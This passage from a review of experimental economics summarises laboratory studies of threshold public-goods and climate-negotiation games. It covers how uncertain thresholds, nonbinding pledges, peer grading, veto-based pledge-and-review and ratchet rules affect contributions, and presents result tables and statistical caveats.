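McBride tested the theory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with students in groups of five that changed every round. In each round, every student received one token and chose whether to keep or contribute it. Most sessions lasted 30 rounds. The benefit was worth three tokens to each player in some sessions and six in others.

| Benefit per player | Tokens needed | Predicted contributors | Average contributors from round 8 |
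|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.45 |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.56 |

Average giving moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. In the seven sessions in which the range changed halfway through, giving moved as predicted in four and the opposite way in three, which is no better than chance. The drop in giving with the smaller benefit comes from a single session.

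The range of one to five offers a clearer test, because a token then has a one-in-five chance of being decisive whatever the other players do. When the benefit is worth three tokens, contributing one token returns 0.6 on average, so players should never contribute, but they did so 50% of the time. When the benefit is worth six, the average return is 1.2, so players should always contribute, but they did so only 70% of the time.

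McBride also asked players how many others they expected to contribute, and used the answers to calculate the probability each player should have assigned to being pivotal. Players contributed less than half the time when this probability was low relative to the cost of contributing, and about three quarters of the time when it was high. They seem to have cared whether they could make a difference, but many contributed when it did not pay or kept their token when contributing would have paid.

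The effect of uncertainty may also depend on the size of the average threshold. Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution*, found that uncertainty raised giving when the average threshold was low. When it was high, giving fell, but not significantly. This resembles the 2026 catastrophe game, in which uncertainty reduced giving only at the higher threshold. A likely reason is that players can afford to give enough to meet even the highest threshold in a low range, while doing so in a high range may take nearly everything they have.

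### Shared resources that can collapse

People can also face a threshold when they take from a common resource, such as a fish stock, instead of paying into a pool. In *Potential disasters can turn the tragedy into success*, Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016) compared groups that harvested from two kinds of renewable stock, one that regrew smoothly and one that regrew much more slowly once it fell below a certain level.

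According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning disasters into success* (2016), players chose their harvests privately but could discuss them. After each round, they heard how much the group had taken and how much was left. They did not know when the experiment would end.

Groups that faced a possible collapse overharvested less and managed the stock more efficiently. In a discussion paper with the same title, Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2014) also found that the two treatments differed even among groups that cooperated, although theory predicted no difference. They argue that the possible collapse made groups communicate better, so that members shared what they knew about the stock and committed more firmly.

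This is evidence that a threshold can help, but not that uncertainty about its location does. The treatments differed in whether the stock could suddenly stop recovering well, not in how precisely players knew where the threshold was. Results have been less encouraging when experimenters have hidden the threshold. Janssen and colleagues report that players generally take too much from a shared resource when they do not know how much harvesting it can sustain. In field experiments where players could talk, uncertainty about the threshold raised cooperation only modestly.

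### Reconciling the results

Most of the experiments agree better than their conclusions suggest once the size of the changes is taken into account.

| Experiment | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold | Format | Change in giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg and colleagues, known odds | €120 | €0 to €240 | Ten rounds, with proposals | −16% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, unknown odds | €120 | €0 to €240 | Ten rounds, with proposals | −32% |
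| Brown and Kroll, equal money | $120 | $0 to $120 | Ten rounds, no messages | −17% |
| McBride, benefit of 3 tokens | 3 tokens | 1 to 5 tokens | New groups each round, no messages | −14% |
| McBride, benefit of 6 tokens | 3 tokens | 1 to 5 tokens | New groups each round, no messages | +4% |

In the one-shot experiment of 2012, by contrast, an uncertain threshold cut giving by about half. The main reason is probably that each contribution achieved little. An expensive chip in that game cost €1 and had at most a one-in-100 chance of being pivotal in preventing a €15 loss. A token in McBride's widest range had a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. The width of a range therefore matters only relative to the size and cost of a contribution and the loss at stake.

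Repetition probably explains why giving held up in the ten-round games, where selfish players would have given at most about 40% of what groups with known odds actually gave. McBride's players also played many rounds, but with new partners each time, so they could not build trust in the same way.

The effect of communication is harder to judge. An uncertain threshold reduced giving by €20 in Dannenberg's experiment, where players made proposals, and by $19 in the first game of Brown and Kroll's, where they could not send messages. Simple proposals may therefore do little to offset uncertainty, although the two experiments also used different ranges and chances of loss. Free discussion could do more. Janssen and colleagues had groups of five students maintain a fictional settlement on Mars through events they had not been told about, such as dust storms and crop failures. The groups that survived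 had exchanged more messages and had more cooperative members, but the content of their messages did not explain their success.

Researchers still disagree about whether unknown odds do more harm than known ones, and whether uncertainty ever raises giving by a useful amount. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Kotani and colleagues (2010) in which moderate uncertainty seemed to help and high uncertainty did harm, as the pivotality theory predicts. McBride's direct test of the theory, however, found only weak effects. It varied both the value of the benefit and the width of the range, but only in groups so small that every token had a good chance of deciding the outcome.

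## What a nonbinding pledge does

Every group in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could exchange proposals and pledges, so the results show when players keep their pledges but not how much they would have given without them. Other experimenters have answered that question by running the same game with and without pledges.

### Pledges, proposals, promises and commitments

In these games, a pledge is a player's announcement of how much he or she will give. The other players see it before they decide what to give, and the player who made it can still give any amount. A proposal suggests a total for the group but assigns no shares, so ten players can all propose 150 chips while each hopes the other nine will contribute them. In free conversation, a player can promise the same amount as in a pledge, but can also give reasons, set conditions and ask for an answer. With an automatic commitment,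 the computer takes the money once the player has agreed, so the player can no longer choose what to give.

Experiments also differ in whether players must make a pledge. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) compares mandatory and optional promises in a game where players move one after another. When promises are optional, a player who stays silent may make the others suspicious.

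A player can use a pledge to tell the others what to expect or to persuade them to give more. The player may also feel obliged to honor the pledge. Each of these should produce a different pattern in the data.

| Use of the pledge | Pledges and contributions | Other players' response | Where the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Close together | They adjust what they give so that the total is right | Where players want to match one another |
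| Persuading | Pledges are higher | They give more at first, then less as they see broken pledges | Early rounds, fading later |
| Obligation | People give more than they would have given without pledging | They may resent or punish a broken pledge | Even in the last round, when breaking the pledge pays |

Different effects of a pledge can produce the same behavior. When keeping a pledge earns a player money, a kept pledge is no evidence that the player felt obliged to keep it. It is better evidence in a prisoners' dilemma, where keeping the pledge costs the player money, but generous people may pledge more and give more even if pledging has no effect on them. Testing whether pledging itself changes how much people give requires a comparison with players who could not pledge.

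### Pledges with a known threshold

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, made this comparison with 240 students in Magdeburg. They used the ten-round game from 2008, with its €120 threshold and 50% chance of loss.

The computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In the equal treatments, it contributed €2 a round for each player, which left everyone with €34 of their €40. In the unequal treatments, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so the "poor" players began round 4 with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Every group then had €36 in its account and needed another €84 over seven rounds, or €2 per player per round.

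In half of the treatments, players made pledges after round 3 and again after round 7. Each player first announced how much they planned to contribute in total over the seven remaining rounds, and later announced a new total for the last three. The screen then showed the sum of everyone's past contributions and pledges, so the group could see whether its plans would reach €120.

| Starting positions | Pledges | Groups that reached €120 | Average total | Average total in failed groups |
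|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 5 of 10 | €96 | €70 |
| Equal | Yes | 7 of 10 | €104 | €63 |
| Unequal | No | 2 of 10 | €101 | €96 |
| Unequal | Yes | 6 of 10 | €108 | €88 |

Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them. Tavoni and colleagues call the increase dramatic, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. For the unequal groups alone, the figure is about 17%.

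Players' pledges were accurate on average. In the last three rounds, equal groups pledged €29.60 and gave €30, while unequal groups pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80. This is consistent with players using pledges to inform each other, and they had a financial reason to be truthful. In an equal group, a player who gave €2 a round ended with €20 if the group succeeded, compared with an expected €17 if everyone stopped giving after round 3.

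Individual players departed from their pledges, and those who departed further were less likely to be in a successful group. A €10 gap between a player's first pledge and later contributions was associated with a chance of success about 40 percentage points lower. Broken pledges may have caused some of these failures, but impending failure can also lead players to break their pledges, since it makes sense to stop giving once the threshold is out of reach.

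Pledges may also have kept groups from giving up. *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, 2010), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that 12 groups had largely stopped contributing by round 7, eight without pledges and four with them.

### Why pledges helped unequal groups most

In equal groups, the obvious plan is for everyone to give €2 a round. In an unequal group, that plan leaves the rich with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could expect the same €14 if nobody gave anything more, so they gain nothing from the plan. If instead each rich player gives €20 over the seven rounds and each poor player gives €8, everyone ends with €20. The poor then gain €6 compared with failure, but the rich gain nothing, because they could also expect €20 if everyone stopped giving.

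Any division between these two leaves both rich and poor players better off than failure, but the two groups disagreed about which division was fair. After the game, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the remaining rounds. Almost all of the poor players and 72% of the rich thought €3 a round was a fair amount for a rich player to give.

A poor player therefore needs to know whether the rich will pay more. Without pledges, the only evidence is what the rich give. Rich players in successful groups gave €3.17 on average in round 4, compared with €2.06 in failed groups. With pledges, a rich player can announce €20 before round 4 begins, and the others can see whether that closes the gap.

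One unequal group without pledges had reached €110 after nine rounds, slightly ahead of the pace it needed. The poor players had given about €22 each by then and added only €2 between them in the last round, apparently expecting the rich to provide the rest. The rich gave €4 between them, and the group finished at €116. Four of the 40 groups in the experiment ended on €116 or €118, all with unequal starting positions.

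These details make it plausible that pledges helped by settling who would pay, though the evidence is weak. With pledges, four more groups out of ten succeeded when players were unequal, and two more out of ten when they were equal. The gap between those increases is far too small to rule out chance. Successful unequal groups also evened out their contributions whether or not they could pledge. In those groups, rich and poor players gave about €20 each over the game, while in failed unequal groups the rich gave €12.83 and the poor €18.17.

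### Votes on who pays what

Each player pledges only their own share, so the pledges may not add up to the threshold. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017), in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, tested a procedure in which each of four players proposed a contribution for every member of the group, and the group then voted on the proposals. A proposal passed only if all four voted for it, and even then it was not binding.

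The 132 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology played ten separate rounds in fixed groups. The threshold was either 12 or 16 units, with equal probability, and each player lost 25 units of experimental money if the group missed it. In some groups, every player paid 1.5 per unit contributed. In others, two players paid 3 and the other two paid 1.

Groups agreed on a plan in 97 of 150 votes. Every plan they adopted raised 16 units and divided the cost equally, even when it would have been cheaper to let the low-cost players give everything. Players then gave exactly what the plan required at least 97% of the time. This was in their interest, because each share cost 6 and a player who gave nothing would have faced at least a 50% chance of losing 25. Uncertainty about the threshold did not undermine cooperation here because any shortfall below 16 brought a large risk.

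| Cost per unit | No vote | Vote, all rounds | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Different | 15.8 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 12.9 |

The vote did not raise average contributions, because groups without one already gave nearly 16 units. Feige and colleagues estimate that groups gave about 1.6 units less after a failed vote than groups that never voted, while groups that reached agreement gave only about 0.1 more. One group disagreed repeatedly, and its contributions fell towards zero.

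A failed vote does not change the payoffs, so a group could still return to a plan that had worked in an earlier round. Some did, but in other groups players seem to have taken the disagreement as a sign that the others would not contribute. Groups with less cooperative members may also have disagreed more often, so the failed vote may not explain the whole shortfall.

### Pledges in games without a threshold

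In a linear game, a player who keeps a pledge loses money. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2002), Bochet, Page and Putterman had students at Brown University play such a game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, a player had 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar contributed returned 40 cents to each member. Some groups could type "possible" contributions before each round and revise them for up to 90 seconds after seeing the others' numbers.

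The announced numbers made no difference to contributions on average. Players gave $4.68 a round with them and $4.75 without, and contributions declined in both treatments. *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) found that players who had announced more or less than the others moved their numbers towards the group's average, whereas announcements should have looked random if nobody took them seriously. A player who announced an extra dollar gave about 30 cents more. This estimate compares the same player across rounds, so it does not merely reflect generous people announcing more. An extra dollar in the others' average announcement went with only 12 cents more, which could be chance, while an extra dollar in what the others had given in the previous round went with 29 cents more.

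Announcements left the average contribution unchanged, but groups differed more from one another. The three best groups with announcements gave more than the three best without them in nine of the ten rounds, and the three worst gave less than the three worst without them, also in nine of the ten. Bochet and Putterman could not test this difference formally, but they identified false announcements as a likely cause. When, over the first four rounds, a group's players gave on average a dollar less than they had announced, contributions in rounds 5 to 9 were about 95 cents lower. Part of this link must come from selfish players, who would mislead the others early and give little later.

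In other groups, Bochet and Putterman tested whether a more explicit commitment would help. After their announcements, subjects could complete the statement "I promise to contribute" with a number or decline to promise. Average contributions did not rise significantly. The test may have been too harsh, because the instructions pointed out that the computer would not stop anyone from typing a different amount, and students in every session chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this.

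Other players still treated the announced numbers as obligations. In versions where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, those who gave less than they had announced lost more than those who gave equally little but hadn't misled anyone. Bochet and Putterman estimate that breaking an explicit promise cost a player about $4 extra. In the published version (2009), they add that a free warning can then replace a costly punishment.

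Broken agreements can undo cooperation that has started well. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements in which everyone had to cooperate fully with agreements that set only a minimum contribution. Groups made full agreements at the start, but some players broke them and cooperation collapsed. Groups were more likely to make and keep the minimum agreements. This fits the behavior of conditional cooperators, who give less when others give less than expected, since a full agreement raises expectations and makes a shortfall more likely. When players could punish one another, full agreements worked better.

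McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2019), in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, studied groups that faced possible damage. In one version, players could pay only for mitigation, which reduced the danger for everyone. In the other, they could also pay for adaptation, which protected themselves. Pledges did not increase average mitigation in the first version. In the second, pledges led players to spend more on mitigation and less on adaptation in the first round, and their spending was more effective.

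A plausible reason is that the two kinds of spending are substitutes. Someone who expects the others to do nothing has a strong reason to buy private protection, and believable pledges weaken that reason. The average effect disappeared in later rounds as players pledged less, though each player's pledge still predicted their mitigation spending.

Results outside these laboratories are also mixed. Dannenberg and Martinsson found only a weak effect of nonbinding agreements among members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal, who have long depended on one another. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025), Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim let participants approve emission pledges by majority vote and concluded that such agreements did not lower emissions.

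By contrast, *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* reports a series of classroom experiments in which announcements raised cooperation, especially when players saw both what each person had announced and what that person then gave. At Brown, players could compare the two within a round, but the computer reshuffled their identifying letters before the next one, so nobody could build a reputation for honesty. This design may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, call the earlier evidence on pledges inconclusive and focus their experiment on what players know about a pledger's trustworthiness.

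### Why conversation works better than numbers

Bochet and colleagues also let some groups talk, in an anonymous chat room or face to face, while playing the same linear game.

| Communication | When | Average contribution out of $10 | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $4.75 | $1.94 |
| Numbers | Before every round | $4.68 | $1.95 |
| Chat room | Before rounds 1, 4 and 7 | $8.14 | $5.21 |
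| Face to face | Five minutes before round 1 | $9.62 | $7.81 |

The groups that exchanged numbers had the most opportunities to communicate but did not benefit from them. A single five-minute meeting more than doubled contributions. In the last round, 25 of the 32 players who had met still gave everything, although no rounds remained after it and they would have earned more by keeping their money. The experimenters had forbidden threats and offers of side payments.

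David Sally's 1995 review of 37 experimental studies with 130 treatments found a similar effect. Face-to-face conversation raised cooperation more than any other feature the review examined, including the monetary gain from cooperating.

The chat room results show that people can cooperate well without seeing or hearing one another, although face-to-face contact may help. Contributions were about 15% lower with the chat room than after a meeting, a difference that chance could produce about 6% of the time. The students knew that they were sharing a room with others from the same fairly small university, so complete strangers might have trusted one another less.

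Unlike a numerical pledge, conversation lets players who understand the game explain it to the others, which matters if confusion is as common as some research on linear games suggests. Players can also propose a joint plan, give reasons for it and ask everyone to agree. About a quarter of the substantive chat messages discussed strategy, such as "If we all keep putting in $10, we'll all earn $25." That message is correct about the group's interest but omits that each player could earn more by contributing less. Most of the other messages expressed commitment to the plan or tried to build team spirit.

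Bochet and Putterman suspected that promises were the main reason communication raises contributions, but adding promises to numerical messages did not raise contributions unless players could also punish. *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) provides further evidence against that explanation. In its experiment, one member of each group could send a free-form text message that the others could not answer. Contributions rose substantially and varied less, and a message sent only once had a lasting effect. The players could not have exchanged promises, so explanation and appeals to the common interest must be able to raise contributions without such an exchange.

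The two studies suggest that a procedure limited to pledged amounts leaves out much of what makes talking effective. They do not show that promises are useless, because a voluntary promise in conversation may create a stronger sense of obligation than a sentence chosen from a menu, and the single sender could still promise something.

### Do pledges work only when keeping them pays?

In theory, a nonbinding pledge can change behavior only if a player who believes the others will keep their pledges also wants to keep his or her own. This theory predicts well which pledges people keep in the experiments. Players kept nearly all of the agreements in Feige's experiment, where breaking one would have cost them money on average. Barrett and Dannenberg's players kept their pledges when they knew the threshold and mostly broke them when it could lie anywhere in a wide range.

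Pledges can raise contributions only if players would otherwise fail to coordinate, as most of Tavoni's unequal groups did. Feige's groups had every reason to keep their agreements, but voting added almost nothing because most groups coordinated without it. The reward for keeping a pledge need not be large, since success was worth only €3 more than failure to each player in Tavoni's equal groups.

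When players earn more by breaking a pledge than by keeping it, numerical pledges have mostly failed to raise average giving for long. The exceptions are the classroom experiments and, briefly, the groups in McEvoy's experiment that could also protect themselves. Announcements also appear to have helped some of Bochet and Putterman's groups cooperate better, while false announcements probably made others worse off. Conversation can work in a prisoners' dilemma even though it is nonbinding, since people who had talked gave nearly everything.

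A direct test of how pledges affect contributions under an uncertain threshold would run the same game with and without pledges, once with a known threshold and once with a wide range of possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups gave more under an uncertain threshold than selfish players would have, but every treatment allowed pledges, so the results don't show whether pledges raised contributions, lowered them or had no effect.

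## Reviewing pledges by grading, voting and repetition

Under the Paris Agreement, countries examine one another's pledges and progress, hoping that this will make the pledges more ambitious and more reliable. Economists have studied three different procedures that they call review. Players can grade what others pledge or give to show approval or disapproval, which does not change anyone's earnings. They can vote on a set of pledges, with each player able to veto it. Or they can look at what everyone has done and then pledge again, sometimes under a rule that forbids giving less than before. Results for one procedure need not hold for another, because a veto, unlike a bad grade, can reduce a free rider's earnings.

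### Grading pledges and contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the effect of approval and disapproval with 195 students in Magdeburg. Each player in a group of five had five cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive ones worth €1 each. Each chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. The threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 100 chips, and missing it cost each player €20. A group was certain to miss it if it gave 50 chips or fewer, and certain to reach it only if it gave all 100.

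With these payoffs, the game is a prisoners' dilemma because the range of possible thresholds is 50 chips wide, far above the dividing line of 21. Once the total is above 50, an expensive chip returns €0.45 on average to its buyer and €2.25 to the group. Each player ends with €24 if everyone gives everything and €14.50 if nobody gives anything.

Players first proposed a total for the group, and the median proposal became its target. They then pledged individual amounts, guessed how much the others would give on average, and contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another on the scale used in German schools, from 1 for "very good" to 6 for "insufficient". They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or after the second stage. Everyone then saw each player's average grade. Each treatment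 had nine or ten groups.

Players in all four treatments could see every pledge and contribution, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an explicit judgment, not the effect of making behavior public.

Players proposed 79 chips on average without grading, and about 13 more when they knew that grades would follow the pledges or come at the very end. Pledges also rose in all three treatments with grades, though the evidence is weaker. Contributions did not rise reliably. The largest increase, 19%, came when players graded one another at the end, and chance alone would produce an increase this large about 11% of the time (P = .112). In that treatment the average chance of catastrophe was 62%, compared with 84% without grades.

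If this increase is real, it was worthwhile, because contributing roughly two more chips each lowered every player's expected loss by €4.40. It could only have come from players anticipating their grades, since nobody could change a contribution after being graded. Most of these groups could still expect a catastrophe.

### From targets to contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg traced how a higher target might lead to higher contributions. Each extra chip in a group's target was associated with 0.21 more chips in a player's pledge. When the others pledged one chip more on average, a player expected about half a chip more from each of them. Players gave 0.77 more chips for each extra chip they expected and 0.31 more for each extra chip they had pledged. Together, these associations imply that a target 13 chips higher would add about two chips to each player's contribution. Grading had no detectable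 effect on contributions apart from this route.

But the experimenters randomized only the grading, so the later links are correlations. Optimistic players may propose, pledge, expect and give more for the same reason, in which case raising the target would not by itself raise contributions. The results give some reason to suspect this, because proposals rose by the same amount whether the grades came right after the pledges or at the end, but contributions were noticeably higher only when the grades came at the end.

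All the groups that gave a lot had high pledges and expectations, but so did some groups that gave little. Players' behavior in the first contribution stage distinguished the high-giving groups from the low-giving ones more clearly.

| | Groups that gave 75 or more | Groups that gave 51 to 74 | Groups that gave 50 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Average target | 94 | 91 | 85 |
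| Average sum of pledges | 91 | 85 | 75 |
| Chips a player expected from each of the others | 16.8 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| First-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Players per group who gave five or fewer in the first stage | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.66 |

Barrett and Dannenberg call players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage free riders, and conclude that one or two of them virtually guarantee a bad outcome. Conditional cooperators see the low contributions and give less in the second stage. The connection is partly arithmetic, since a group in which two players stop at five chips can't give more than 70. But if only one player stops at five, the group can still give 85. Only one of the 11 most successful groups had an early free rider, so the other players' reactions probably mattered too.

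### What players graded

The timing of the review determined what players rewarded. When they graded right after the pledges, each additional chip pledged improved a player's grade by a third of a point. When they graded between the two stages, grades depended only on contributions. When they graded at the end, giving more still improved the grade, but having pledged more made it worse, because many players who had pledged a lot had given little. An early review can therefore reward pledges that players later break.

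Grades got worse as the game went on, from an average of 2.1 after the pledges to 3.6 at the end. Players also judged themselves more leniently than others did, giving themselves an average of 2.4 in the final review. This gap had no detectable effect on what they did next.

Earlier experiments gave reason to expect disapproval to have a stronger effect. Barrett and Dannenberg cite studies by Masclet and colleagues (2003) and by López-Pérez and Vorsatz (2010), in which people responded to others' feedback although it cost them nothing directly, but add that the climate problem differs from those situations in important ways. One likely difference is how much money a player had to give up to earn approval. If the rest of the group gave everything, a player who kept all 15 expensive chips gained €8.25 on average, which is a lot to give up for a better grade. Disapproval may work better when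 backed by financial penalties, and other researchers have since combined peer evaluation with automatic fines for missed pledges.

### Harstad's bargaining model

Letting parties veto pledges gives their judgments financial consequences. In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining*, Harstad (2022) modelled negotiations in which each party proposes only its own contribution. Everyone sees the proposals, which take effect only if all parties accept them. If anyone refuses, the parties start again after a delay, which leaves them worse off because they must wait for the benefits.

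A party rejects the current pledges if

value of the current pledges < (1 − cost of delay) × value of the pledges expected next time.

Suppose everyone knows that waiting another round would reduce a deal's value to each party by 5%. Each party will then accept any set of pledges worth at least 95% of what it expects in the next round. Any party can therefore pledge slightly less than the others expect, and the veto won't deter it because everyone knows that the others would lose more by vetoing than by accepting the lower pledge. Since this is true in every round, no agreement to contribute more can last, and each party ends up doing only what it would have done alone.

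The result changes if nobody knows how much the others will mind a delay when they vote. A government's willingness to wait may depend on the news, an approaching election, or what else needs its attention that month. A party that lowers its pledge then runs some risk that another party will be patient enough to reject it. If this risk is large enough, parties pledge more than they would contribute alone.

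Harstad finds that pledges rise as patience becomes harder to predict. They also rise with the number of parties, because more parties might refuse. Pledges fall when patience is correlated across parties, because a party that pledges too little is then most likely to be refused when delay does it little harm too. Even the higher pledges generally fall short of what would be best for everyone.

These predictions apply to equilibria in which parties ignore past rounds. If parties can respond to a low pledge by switching to a deal that is worse for the offender, and rounds follow one another quickly, almost any outcome that benefits everyone can be an equilibrium, even without uncertainty. Harstad argues that such strategies are hard to coordinate, particularly when governments keep replacing their negotiators.

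### A veto in the laboratory

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of an earlier draft of the model with 310 participants at the University of Auckland. Two players each had 12 units and could contribute any even number of them. Each unit contributed returned 0.75 to both players, so a player earned

12 − own contribution + 0.75 × total contribution of the pair.

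Two players each earned 18 if both gave everything and 12 if both gave nothing. Participants played 20 rounds with partners drawn at random. One treatment was this game without pledges. In the other three, players made pledges, saw each other's pledges and then voted on whether to accept them. If both accepted, the computer carried out the pledges. If either refused, neither player contributed and both received a fallback payment.

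In one of the treatments with a vote, the fallback payoff was always 12. A selfish player who has pledged everything should accept a partner's pledge of as little as 4, because the agreement still pays 12. Each player can therefore pledge much less than the other, and in equilibrium both pledge 2 or nothing.

In the other two treatments, each player's fallback was equally likely to be 6 or 18. A player with 18 resembles a country that loses little by waiting. In theory, players who learned both fallbacks only after pledging should pledge everything. If the partner pledges 12, a player who also pledges 12 is sure of earning 18. A player who pledges nothing earns 21 if the partner accepts, but a partner with a fallback of 18 will refuse, leaving the player with a fallback of 6 or 18. Pledging nothing therefore earns only 16.5 on average.

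| Procedure | Predicted average pledge | Actual average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | no pledges | no pledges | no vote | 2.6 |
| Veto, fallback of 12 | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Veto, fallbacks of 6 or 18 known before pledging | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Veto, fallbacks of 6 or 18 learned after pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

The veto raised contributions most when the fallback was fixed, although theory gave it almost no role there. Contributions were twice as high as without a vote and did not decline over the 20 rounds. When fallbacks were uncertain, players pledged about half of what theory predicted, and contributions fell over time. Average earnings were about 10% higher in all three veto treatments than in the ordinary game, with no clear difference among the three. In the treatment with unequal fallbacks, players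 gave less but knew when cooperation was worthwhile. They agreed in over 80% of cases when both fallbacks were 6 and in about 10% when both were 18.

Lippert and Tremewan attribute the result to conditional cooperators, who in the ordinary game must give before they know what their partner will do. With a veto, they can pledge a lot to every new partner and refuse if the partner pledges too little, so they have no reason to lower their pledges after a bad experience.

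A veto is also a cheap way to punish a low pledge. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, a veto costs the higher pledger 1.5 and the lower pledger 7.5. Players cast 90% of their votes for the more profitable option, but about 6% of votes sacrificed money in a way that also hurt the partner, which was enough to make low pledges risky. With a fixed fallback, the most profitable pledge was 8, which earned 25% more on average than pledging nothing.

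Uncertainty seems to have made people too forgiving for the mechanism to work. When players learned the fallbacks only after pledging, those who drew 18 and faced a partner with 6 voted against their own interest to help that partner 19% of the time, compared with 9% when both knew the fallbacks beforehand. Players may have excused a low pledge because the partner had not known who would be in the stronger position. Pledging everything was still the most profitable choice, but it earned only about 10% more than pledging nothing.

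The experiment tests a veto over binding pledges. Once both players had accepted, neither could give less than promised, and a player contributed alone only if he or she had agreed to it. Nonbinding pledges provide neither protection, since players can approve one another's pledges and then keep their money. The experiment also used groups of two, the smallest possible size. A player who refuses one bad partner loses little, but in a larger group that needs unanimity, a single refusal also cancels the contributions of everyone who pledged generously.

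### Rules against lowering contributions

The Paris Agreement requires each new national pledge to go beyond the last, a rule often called a ratchet. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested such rules with 340 participants in groups of four. In each of five rounds, a player had 100 units to keep or contribute, and each additional unit contributed cost more than the one before. A selfish player would therefore give 15 units a round, while the group would do best if everyone gave 90. Groups played this five-round game five times, starting afresh each time.

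Some groups could choose any contribution in each round. In other groups, players could never give less than in the round before, and in a third set they had to give more each time. In theory, these rules should make little difference, because a selfish player gives 15 in every round with or without the rule against reductions, and between 13 and 17 if contributions must rise.

| Rule | First round | Last round | Average |
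|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 52 | 36 | 45 |
| Contributions may not fall | 23 | 39 | 32 |
| Contributions must rise | 23 | 38 | 30 |

Rules that barred players from reducing their contributions reversed the usual decline over the rounds, but players started so low that total contributions were about 30% lower than without the rules. By the last round, groups under these rules gave barely more than groups that could reduce their contributions.

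People start low because the rule makes early generosity harder to undo. A player who gives 50 instead of 15 earns 24.5 less in that round, whatever the others do. Without the rule, a player may take this risk once to see whether the others cooperate, and go back to 15 if they don't. Under the rule, that player must keep giving at least 50 and loses 122.5 over the five rounds. The rule also protects free riders, because the others can no longer respond by giving less.

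Participants' reactions to being exploited support this explanation. Under the two rules, those who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cut their contributions in the next by more than other players did. When contributions were unrestricted, having given more than the others made no clear difference. But the fall in the first round of the first game shows that many players saw the risk of being exploited before they experienced it.

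Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, again found that groups gave less when they could not reduce their contributions. This is only partly a replication, because 57 of the 76 groups in that comparison came from the earlier experiment. The new groups, who played online, showed the same pattern but were too few for a statistically reliable result.

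Alt and colleagues also tried to remove players' fear of starting with a high contribution. Before the first round, each player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. Proposing a high minimum is safe because a player has to match it only if everyone else proposes at least as much. Groups gave 52 units on average when the minimum was binding and 41 when it was not, compared with 33 under the rule against reductions alone. Chance could produce the increase from 33 to 41 about 17% of the time.

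In the first of the five games, groups with a nonbinding minimum gave 51 units, slightly more than the 46 given by groups with a binding minimum. By the last game, the nonbinding groups gave 38 and the binding groups gave 56. Players lowered both their proposals and their contributions after seeing others give less than the agreed minimum.

### Small steps and easier beginnings

Gallier and Sturm report that a rule against reducing pledges raised contributions in experiments by Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001). Players in those experiments could revise their pledges continuously during each round, and only the final pledge counted. Under the rule, they could start near zero and raise their pledges as others did, and their pledges in one round did not restrict them in the next. Gallier and Sturm's players, however, had to commit for a whole round before seeing what anyone else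 would do.

Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested both features together with 368 participants. Groups of four played a linear game for five rounds, with 100 units per player in each round. Half of the groups made one contribution decision a round. The other half could spread the same 100 units over five decisions and, after each one, saw what the others had given. Within each half, some groups could not give less in a round than they had in the previous one.

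| Decisions per round | Could contributions fall between rounds? | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 46 | 11 | 32 |
| One | No | 21 | 36 | 29 |
| Five | Yes | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| Five | No | 47 | 68 | 58 |

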